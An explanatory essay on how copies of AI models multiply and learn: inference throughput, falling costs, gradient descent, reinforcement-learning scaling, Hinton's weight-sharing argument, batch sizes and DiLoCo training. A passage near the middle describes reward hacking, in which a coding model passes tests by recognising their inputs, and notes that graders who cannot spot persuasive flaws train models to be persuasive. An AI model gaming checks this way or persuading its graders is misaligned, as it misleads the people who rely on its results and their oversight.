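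| Users on the rack | Time per round | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 seconds | 380 | 667,000 |

Increasing the number of users from 100 to 869 slows each user by about 30 per cent and raises the rack's total output sixfold. Beyond 869 users, doubling the number halves each user's speed. Real racks are slower than this simple model predicts, and Epoch cut its throughput estimate by more than a third after comparing it with benchmark results. Longer texts lower the threshold to about 130 users when each submits 25,000 tokens.

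Dean forecast in April 2025 that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power, mostly with specialised chips, to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed. They would produce as much in total as 50 million copies at human speed, but by Amdahl's law the million faster copies would be far more useful for work that can't be divided among them, such as a long proof.

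### More work from the same chips

Better software also raises the number of AI workers, because it lets the same chips do more. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, and software accounts for a factor of 3 in that growth. They measure software progress by how much less computing it takes to reach the same performance. For example, the computing needed to train a network that matches AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognises objects in photographs, has since fallen about threefold a year. They also cite a newer estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models.

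These gains are in training, but the number of workers depends on inference. For inference, the DeepMind report uses a conservative estimate of a threefold gain a year, based on open models and a much shorter record. Combined with better hardware, this would make a fixed amount of AI work at least four times cheaper to run each year, even if companies stopped increasing their spending. At four times a year, a job that needs 1 billion dollars of computing today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and just under 1,000 dollars in ten.

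The DeepMind report's factor of 1.5 a year for computing per dollar fits the long-run record. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs roughly 200 times as well, making it about 37 times more cost-effective. That is a gain of almost exactly 1.5 times a year over nine years. The report's spending factor has weaker support. If total purchases of computing power keep growing at Epoch's recent rate of 2.5 times a year, effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year instead of 11.25. Over ten years, it would grow by a factor of about 560 million, compared with 10 billion in the DeepMind report.

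Even this smaller gain may not all go towards running more workers. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers may use much of it for research or for simulations that generate training data. Some tasks may also continue to require the largest model available. In cyber-defence, for instance, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it.

### What a fixed result costs

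Prices are another check on these gains. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The study, by Emberson and Roodman, used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. For each date, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score, counting both the price per token and the number of tokens used.

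Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice science test. OpenAI's o3 answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level, by 66 per cent a quarter, equivalent to about 75-fold a year. Two years later they are falling by 32 per cent a quarter, equivalent to about 5-fold a year. A possible explanation, which Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also reports, is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from lower profit margins, which don't free any chips to run more workers. Some developers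 may also train their models specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would make the models look better value than they are.

Other measurements show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices between January 2025 and July 2026. The price per token of the same model fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Adjusted for the growing ability of the models on sale, prices fell by about 40 per cent a year, far less than 13-fold. The data did not establish any fall in the price per completed task. Emberson and Roodman's result applies to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, and few customers do that.

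*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, shows how both kinds of result can be true. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, and models can now reliably answer nearly two thirds of the questions for about a cent each. But on questions that both older and recent models could answer fully, the median cost of a full-credit answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9. Within each question the cost rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. A score of 95 per cent on all 150 answers costs about 8 dollars, and another 3.5 points cost a further 20 dollars.

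For counting workers, the threefold yearly gain in inference efficiency is therefore a safer guide than the 13-fold fall in price.

### Why long tasks cost more

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the hourly cost of AI agents on the longest tasks they can do with a programmer's $120 an hour. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and an agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord took a METR chart of time horizon against money spent and divided cost by task length to get an hourly rate.

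Each agent on the chart is cheapest per hour at a particular task length. At that length, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost 40 dollars. Beyond it, extra spending lengthens the tasks an agent can manage by less and less. Near their limits, Grok 4 cost 13 dollars an hour and o3 cost 350. GPT-5 cost about 13 dollars an hour on 45-minute tasks and 120 on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 240 dollars instead of 10. GPT-5 still failed half the time.

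This could make the worker count much smaller. At GPT-5's price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, 120 dollars an hour buys 12 million tokens, or 96 million in an eight-hour day. OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens would then support only about 200,000 digital workers on two-hour tasks, half the low end of Epoch's interval. Ord suspects the chart's costs for OpenAI models are several times too high, so the true number may be closer to a million.

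It is less clear whether hourly costs are also rising over time. Agents can cost more because they take on bigger jobs, for which a person would also charge more, or because they use more computing for each hour of human work they replace. Only the second makes them less competitive with people. Ord's hourly rate adjusts for job size, but much of his argument relies on agents working near their limits, where extra computing improves results little. A better model can often do the same task without nearing its limits. GPT-5, for example, cost 13 dollars an hour on 45-minute tasks, well below o3's lowest hourly rate at any task length.

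Ord finds that models with longer time horizons tend to have higher hourly costs even at their cheapest points, though the correlation is weak. He calls his evidence moderate, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would be the direct test. Until someone does that for newer models, it is reasonable to expect that agents will be able to do long tasks some time before they can do them cheaply.

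### Tasks are not jobs

Epoch says that 7 million digital workers could not have replaced 7 million employees. The count covers only tasks the AI can already do, and most jobs also include tasks it can't. Suppose agents can do 90 per cent of a team's work and people have to do the rest. By Amdahl's law, the team can then work at most ten times as fast, however many digital workers it has.

The count is probably too high for an ordinary office, because METR's tasks come with a clear goal. An experienced engineer spends much of the day working out what the task is, using unwritten knowledge of the customers and the code. An agent without that knowledge may use many tokens on the wrong solution, and someone then has to catch the mistake.

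On the other hand, Epoch expects the count to understate AI's economic impact once AI systems can do things that no person can. But more chips alone won't give an agent a skill it lacks. In the example of the team, people keep doing the last 10 per cent until the model improves.

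## How tuning parameters improves a model and all its copies

Developers train models by gradient descent, a method that applies one rule to every parameter, or weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight. With a weight of 2 and an input of 3, it predicts 6, but the correct answer, called the target, is 9. The loss measures how bad the prediction is. Here it is half the squared error, ½ × (6 − 9)² = 4.5. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. For this loss it equals the error times the input, (6 − 9) × 3 = −9, which is negative because a larger weight would reduce the loss. Subtracting the gradient times a step size of 0.1 gives a new weight of 2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9. The prediction rises from 6 to 8.7 and the loss drops to 0.045. A second step brings the prediction to 8.97.

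Larger steps are not always faster. At a step size of 0.3, the first step would take the prediction to 14.1, further from 9 than it started, and each later step would miss by more.

A language model's loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Software works backwards through the network to find the gradients for all the weights at once, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction did. Training therefore needs about six operations per parameter per token, compared with two for inference. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 10^25 FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chips did for customers in a single day of 2025.

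### From raw text to a finished model

Those 33 trillion tokens are used in pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as highly data- and compute-intensive. It describes post-training, which covers everything afterwards, as moderately compute-intensive but highly labour-intensive, because developers repeatedly adjust the model and test it.

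Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, which changes the training text but not the update rule. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists about 5.27 million examples for one model. Just over half are mathematics and code answers that the model's developers obtained with the help of other models.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a program scores them. The mathematics stage of the same project had 550 steps. In each step, the model attempted 128 problems 16 times each, for about 1.1 million attempts in all. DeepSeek's version of the method compares attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right, or all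 wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems that the model solves some of the time.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then distilled more than ten teachers into one model. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student can learn quickly because it gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

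Developers can also store a change in skill separately from the model. A network's weights form large grids, or matrices, and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes these and learns two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Their product is a correction for every weight in the large matrix, but together they contain only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. Because each row of the correction has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows, the method suits a style or a narrow skill better than a large body of new knowledge.

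If this ratio held for every matrix in a 100-gigabyte model, the correction would take up less than a gigabyte. An operator could load the model once and give some copies a correction for tax law and others one for chemistry, without each copy needing its own full set of parameters.

### One training bill for many copies

The argument about groups of machines needs this because training is paid for once. If training costs *T*, the developer runs *N* copies, and running each copy costs *c*, the cost per copy is

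*T*/*N* + *c*.

Second Thoughts puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions of dollars, so this example uses 3 billion dollars for *T*. The calculation for *c* starts with the 2.7 million tokens a day that Epoch AI's estimates imply for one digital worker. At GPT-5's price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, those tokens cost 27 dollars a day, or 6,750 dollars for 250 working days.

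| Copies, each doing one digital worker's job for a year | Training cost per copy | Running cost per copy | Total per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,000,000 | $6,750 | $3,006,750 |
| 1 million | $3,000 | $6,750 | $9,750 |
| 7 million | $430 | $6,750 | $7,180 |

People don't get this discount. At Sotala's lower figure of 216,000 dollars per child, raising 7 million people costs about 1.5 trillion dollars, before any professional training. If a course in a new skill costs 2,000 dollars per person, teaching all of them costs 14 billion dollars. If a developer spends 5 million dollars fine-tuning a model for the same skill, the cost is about 70 cents for each of 7 million copies.

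The comparison overstates the machines' advantage in a few ways. Seven million people can study at the same time, so teaching them takes no longer than teaching one. A person may use an education for forty years, while a developer may replace a model within a year and spend most of *T* again. *T* should also include the failed experiments. Training is also very inefficient. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay about the laboratories' research plans, estimates that models are a millionth as efficient as humans at learning from examples. The optimists it describes reply that this hardly matters when the cost is spread over billions of user sessions.

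Sharing spreads the training cost, *T*, over more copies but doesn't reduce *c*, the cost of running each one. At 7 million copies, training accounts for only 6 per cent of the cost in the table, so adding more copies saves almost nothing. A training method that improves the model by making it write longer answers could even raise the total cost, because each copy would cost more to run.

### What developers can edit

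A developer can save all of a model's parameters before changing them, test the new version against the old one on identical questions, and restore the old one if it did better. Nobody can do this with a brain. Teachers cannot undo a bad lesson, and surgeons cannot set the strength of a chosen connection between neurons and then try a different strength.

Developers have also learned to adjust some broad traits deliberately. To give a model three levels of effort, DeepSeek trained specialist models with different penalties for length and different limits on how much text they could use. It also trained the model to work with most of its parameters rounded to four binary digits. This saves memory, whereas people can't choose to store what they've learned in less space.

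But developers still mostly rely on results to guide their tuning. Methods exist for changing a single stored fact, but they don't reliably change the other facts that follow from it. For example, after an edit that changes which city a landmark is in, a model may still give directions to it through the old city.

Training can also strengthen incorrect behavior along with correct behavior. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where software can check each move exactly. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on worked-out continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found the whole solution. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles,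 it brought out some correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced incorrect ones.

### How much more skill more training buys

Until recently, post-training used little computing compared with pretraining. In a 2025 analysis covered by The Decoder, Epoch AI put the reasoning stage of typical models at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, while the whole training of xAI's Grok 3 took over 10^26. Post-training's share has risen quickly since. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took about as much computing as pretraining. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), the coding-software company Cursor said that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model, and that post-training had now used more computing than the base model's pretraining. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement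 Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports a similar shift at Scale AI, a supplier of training data, where more than half of the training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

Spending on post-training has improved models. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. Cursor also reports steady improvement, especially on difficult problems, though it measured this with an internal test.

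In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord argued that these gains would soon become too expensive. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rise with computing. A hundredfold increase in computing for inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second slope is roughly half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 per cent through training would take twice as many factors of ten, or a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this fairly well, rising from 26 to 88 per cent over about four factors of ten.

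Ord attributes the early success of reinforcement learning to its small starting point. If it adds 1 per cent to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost, which a company will barely notice. Once the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase takes the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

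The raw FLOP count understates the expense of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 per cent during pretraining, because much of the work is generating attempts. At the middle of each range, reinforcement learning takes about twice as many chip-hours as pretraining for the same number of operations.

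A plausible reason for the weak returns is that a right-or-wrong mark gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, while pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that training on such marks provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining.

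Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from slopes read off a few points on charts that give little detail. Better training algorithms can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek uses. Because the slope determines how many factors of ten a given improvement takes, doubling it would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one.

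Epoch AI has the stronger argument here. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it took up a tiny share of the budget, so charts from that period are a poor guide to what an optimised method can do. But that doesn't show that the returns are good. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that results in the game Craftax did not follow one simple trend throughout training, and it argues that no scaling law will hold for every task. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) did find predictable rules for dividing computing between more problems and more attempts at each, but they depend on the base model and the set of problems. A slope measured on competition mathematics may therefore not apply to accountancy.

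### Pretraining still matters

Ord also assumed that gains from pretraining had stalled, which was roughly true for OpenAI when he wrote. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on figures that OpenAI released in November 2026, reports that the company's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The loss then fell greatly by GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that this pattern is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text. But if the recent improvement is real, developers have regained a source of progress that his forecast left out.

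Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more productive. Shen and colleagues tried 36 combinations of the two and found that, for the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. The pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. These models are tiny by current standards, but Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes the same link between pretraining loss and later performance in Cursor's much larger coding model.

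In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed. For the larger models, however, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and sometimes lowered it slightly. So an operator with one copy gained a lot, while an operator with 16 copies and a reliable way to recognise the correct answer gained little or nothing. Extra pretraining often helped the second operator more than reinforcement learning did.

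Ord finds that most of the benefit in the first reasoning models depended on their writing far more text, about 30 times as much in one example. This multiplied *c*, the cost of running each copy, while training cost only about 1 per cent more.

Epoch AI replies that these costs fall over time. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Some savings of this kind come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's reasoning. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

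Ord expected more gains in 2026 despite his estimate. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he saw room for about two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning and predicted "appreciable slowing" from 2027. It is too early to check that prediction.

### Where tuning stops working

Since all skills share the same weights, learning one can damage another. Suppose the single-weight model has reached a weight of 3 and correctly turns an input of 3 into 9. Training it on a new example with an input of 2 and a target of 2 gives an error of 4 and a gradient of 8, so one step at the old step size lowers the weight to 2.2. The model is now closer on the new example, but it answers the old one with 6.6. A network with billions of weights has far more room to keep skills apart, but developers still can't ignore the problem. In its final stage, DeepSeek replaced reinforcement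 learning on a mixture of fields with distillation from specialists, because older ways of combining skills often made performance worse. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training, or keep a skill in a separate low-rank correction.

A limit that is harder to overcome is that reinforcement learning needs a score. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't easily score how well a manager handled a dispute. Ord notes in the discussion thread that reinforcement learning therefore improves only the abilities that have checkable answers and that companies care enough to train, and that benchmarks are now less representative of a model's other abilities.

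A task can be hard to practise even when its result is easy to check. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of online shopping, where it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but Amazon would block a thousand agents rehearsing the same purchase. Programming is easier to practise because a developer can give each agent an identical copy of the software and let them all try at once. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of such isolated environments on one cluster. For shopping or office work, somebody first has to build a convincing imitation of the website, which takes a lot of labour.

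People disagree about whether enough of these environments would produce general skill. The laboratories are betting that practice on millions of tasks will teach models to persist, recover from errors and cope with ambiguity anywhere. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that some generalisation occurs, "but there are fundamental limitations". Rane's company sells environments and would sell more if each skill needed its own, but agents' slow progress in using ordinary computer programs also suggests that generalisation is limited.

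Pretraining also faces a shortage, because developers are running out of high-quality human text. Genewein and colleagues think models may overcome this fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate through interaction with simulations and the real world. This works best where the simulation is accurate or the result is easy to check, so it turns much of the data problem into the problem of scoring.

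Scores can also go up for the wrong reason. A coding model can pass ten tests by solving the problem, or by recognising the ten inputs and printing the expected outputs, which researchers call reward hacking. If only the test results count, training strengthens both habits equally. The training set-up can also reward a habit by accident. DeepSeek found that restarting interrupted answers from the beginning would teach its model to be brief, because short answers are more likely to finish before the next interruption. DeepSeek avoided this by saving each answer token by token and resuming where it had stopped.

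Work is hardest to grade when it is better than the grader could do. Some fields avoid this problem. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, became stronger than earlier programs by playing against itself, because the rules of a game determine who won, however strange the moves look to a person. In formal mathematics, software can check each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, although this doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

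Most expert work has no such referee. To train on tasks without checkable answers, DeepSeek has the model grade attempts against written criteria and trains its grading as well. DeepSeek reports robust scores with little human labelling, but the same weights produce and grade the work, so the model may well miss its own mistakes. If human graders do the scoring instead and cannot tell an excellent research plan from a persuasive one, their scores train the model, and therefore every copy, to be persuasive.

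## How copies can pool what each has learned

When a developer tunes a model, the result goes to every copy. Copies can also study different material and combine their results, so each ends up with what all of them learned. Geoffrey Hinton built a series of lectures around this possibility in 2023. It is his main reason for thinking digital systems may overtake people.

### Hinton's case for digital learning

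For fifty years Hinton believed that AI would work better if it were more like the brain. He told a panel in October 2023 that he had changed his mind that spring while looking for ways to make AI use less energy. MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines published the transcript (CBMM 2023).

Digital chips use a lot of energy to keep every signal clearly a 0 or a 1, which lets any two chips give the same answer from the same parameters. Analog hardware could multiply with less energy. If a component's conductance, or how easily it passes current, represents a weight, and a voltage represents the input, the current that flows is their product. Joining the wires adds the products. But no two such components are quite alike. A learning algorithm could make use of one chip's quirks, but the weights it found would work properly only on that chip. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because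 the knowledge dies with the hardware.

An analog machine would therefore have to teach a younger one, which would learn by imitating its outputs, much as a student model does in distillation. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". He argues that digital copies can skip it because thousands of them can study thousands of datasets and average their weight changes.

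Hinton accepts that analog hardware uses far less energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a Blackwell GPU with its share of the data centre needs about a hundred times as much. He told the panel that digital intelligence is probably better but uses too much energy to have evolved. But he thinks backpropagation, the standard way of finding a network's gradients, scales much better than any learning method yet found for analog machines. He described one alternative to backpropagation in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, according to CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

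*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also names high communication bandwidth as a reason an AI that only imitates people could surpass them. Like Hinton's abstracts, the paper states the advantage without measuring it.

### One round of averaging

Suppose two copies of the earlier one-weight model both start with a weight of 2, when the right multiplier is 3. The first gets the same example as before, an input of 3 and a target of 9, so its gradient is again −9. The second gets an input of 1 and a target of 3, so its gradient is (2 − 3) × 1 = −1. The copies exchange gradients and average them, which gives −5. With a step size of 0.1, both then raise their weight from 2 to 2.5.

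The second copy now turns an input of 3 into 7.5 instead of 6, although it never received that example. Alone, it would have reached a weight of only 2.1. The first copy would have done better alone this time, with a weight of 2.9. Averaging helps over many steps because a single example often moves the weight in the wrong direction.

Engineers do the same with every weight in a large model, and call it data-parallel training. One computer that processed both examples together would also have got −5. Averaging after every step therefore gives the group the same result a single learner would have got from all the data, but sooner. At 240,000 tokens a day, Epoch AI's figure for human thought, one person would need about 376,000 years to read the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's training data.

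According to a lecture summary on the website Stellar Moments, Hinton compares this to a thousand students who each take a different course but keep sharing weights. After a few years, every student knows what all thousand courses taught. Copies that synchronise after every step also share what they learn, so none is ever the only one that knows a subject.

### Forty seconds or 13,000 years

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits. The full set takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A network link that carries 400 gigabits a second can send it in 40 seconds. (Hinton's own figure, in an interview clip that CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* transcribes, is on the order of a trillion bits, or about one per connection.)

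Speech is far slower, carrying about 39 bits a second by the estimate of Coupé, Oh and colleagues in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019). They recorded ten native speakers in each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, and multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which is higher when the syllable is harder to predict from the one before. Spanish speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers but put less information into each, so the two languages convey information at nearly the same rate (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, 2019). At 39 bits a second, 1.6 × 10^13 bits would take about 13,000 years.

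The network link is therefore about 10 billion times as fast, but it doesn't pass on 10 billion times as much knowledge, because many of the bits in a set of weights are redundant. A low-rank correction for a narrow skill has less than 1 per cent as many numbers as the full set. It would cross the same link in about a third of a second, but take about 100 years to read aloud. Updates contain a lot of redundancy too. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared methods of synchronising a small language model on two machines. One method sent 94 gigabytes in total and another sent 6.7, about a fourteenth as much, with almost no loss in performance. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, was 35.35 with the first method and 35.48 with the second.

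Speech, on the other hand, uses what the listener already knows. "The bridge is closed" takes about two seconds to say and can change a commuter's whole route. Two copies of a model would do better to send each other that sentence than a trillion adjusted weights. A speaker can also address a thousand people at once, and a book can reach millions. Sharing weights has its greatest advantage for skills that are hard to put into words, such as spotting a faulty weld by eye. An expert may need years to teach that skill to an apprentice, while a model's copies can receive it in under a minute.

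### Weights that cannot be averaged

Copies can pool their learning this way only if they have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of parameters. If one model's grids of weights are larger than another's, most weights have no counterpart to average with. Models from two companies, or from two generations at the same company, usually have to exchange text or learn from each other's outputs, which is the slow method Hinton says brains use.

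The copies also need a common starting point. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by another. It triples the input with weights of 1 and 3, and also with weights of −1 and −3. Averaging the two pairs gives weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged model would output 0 for every input.

Large networks have a vast number of such equivalent arrangements. For instance, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output. Networks that start from different random numbers tend to settle into different arrangements, so averaging them can destroy what both have learned. Copies that start together and synchronise often stay similar enough for averaging to work, but they can become too different if they train separately for too long.

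### How many learners are worth having

Adding more copies brings diminishing returns, even when they are perfectly matched. More copies can process a larger batch, which is the set of examples whose gradients the system averages for one update. The average is an estimate, and as with an opinion poll, enlarging the sample helps less and less once the estimate is already accurate.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a rule that is still the usual starting point. If *S* is the number of steps that training takes to reach a given performance, *E* is the number of examples it uses, and *S*<sub>min</sub> and *E*<sub>min</sub> are the smallest possible values of each, then

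(*S*/*S*<sub>min</sub> − 1) × (*E*/*E*<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is *E*<sub>min</sub>/*S*<sub>min</sub>. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

| Batch size, compared with the critical size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Examples, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 times | 1.1 times |
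| Equal | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 1.01 times | 101 times |

Going from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by more than 80 per cent and less than doubles the work. The last row takes nine times as much work as the row above it and saves only 8 per cent of the steps.

McCandlish and colleagues predicted the critical size from the noise scale, which compares how much the gradient varies between examples with the size of the average gradient. Their derivation relied on assumptions they called unfounded, but it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on eight tasks. Those batches ranged from tens of thousands of images to millions of moments in the video game Dota 2. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition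 rather than an exact way to find the critical size.

Later researchers measured the limit directly. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that it grows mainly with the amount of training data, and much less with the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fit as a formula:

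critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47.

Ten times as much data therefore supports a batch only about three times as large, so the number of steps that must run one after another grows about 3.4-fold.

For 33 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of about 52 million tokens. That paper used the formula for at most 152 billion tokens, far fewer than 33 trillion, so the figure is only a rough guide. If each copy reads 8,000 tokens per step, a batch of 52 million tokens is enough for about 6,500 copies, which fits Hinton's talk of thousands of copies. A million copies would make a batch about 150 times the critical size, and nearly all the extra reading would be wasted.

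Better methods can raise the limit. For 10.4 billion training tokens, the formula gives about 1.2 million tokens per batch, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no loss of quality at 2 million. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer rule for turning gradients into weight changes, keeps working at much larger batches than AdamW, the common choice. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the limit also rises during training, climbing quickly from near zero and then levelling off. When batches started small and were enlarged during training, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better result in 43 per cent fewer steps.

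Reinforcement learning may be able to use more copies, since McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning tasks to have noisier gradients. An agent's success can depend on luck, and it is often unclear which of its actions mattered, so averaging keeps helping up to a larger number of attempts.

### Training that communicates rarely

Copies can also do more work between exchanges. In DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, each copy takes many ordinary training steps on its own data. The system then averages how far the copies' weights have moved and applies the result to the shared model. Suppose two copies start with a weight of 2, and one moves to 2.9 and the other to 2.3. Their movements average 0.6, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 2.6. DiLoCo works better than plain averaging because it adds momentum, which carries part of earlier movements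 forward.

In the 2025 comparison on two machines, the model got slightly worse as synchronisation became less frequent. Perplexity was 34.13 when the machines synchronised after every step, 35.35 when they did so every 128 steps, and 36.37 every 512 steps. With four machines, the 128-step version did better than the one that synchronised after every step, which suggests that differences of this size are partly chance. The reported traffic fell from 200,000 gigabytes to 94, a reduction of about 2,100 times. Exchanging data 128 times less often would explain only a small part of that, so the baseline probably sent more than it needed to.

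Google has taken the method furthest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the copies no longer wait for one another. A central program collects weights from whichever copies are ready, gives more influence to those that have processed more tokens, and sends the combined weights back in pieces. This matters because chips in large clusters fail often. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure about every 26 seconds.

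In Google's simulation of such a cluster, a single synchronised group spent 27 per cent of its time on useful work if every failure stopped it, and 58 per cent if it could carry on without the failed chips. Eight separate learners spent 88 per cent. NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, compares the 88 with the 27, but 58 is the fairer comparison. The researchers also simulated the failures, and physically used only about a thousand chips.

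NeuronFeed also reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At 2 gigabits a second, sending 12 billion 16-bit weights once takes about a minute and a half. That is far too slow to do after every training step, but it is manageable if exchanges are rare or run in the background.

Douillard (2026) acknowledges in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that most frontier training still depends on large groups of chips working in near-perfect synchrony. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, July 2026) still described the distributed approach as research. Drift also remains a risk. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) keeps more chips busy by letting copies synchronise only approximately, but its results show that training becomes less stable if the copies differ too much.

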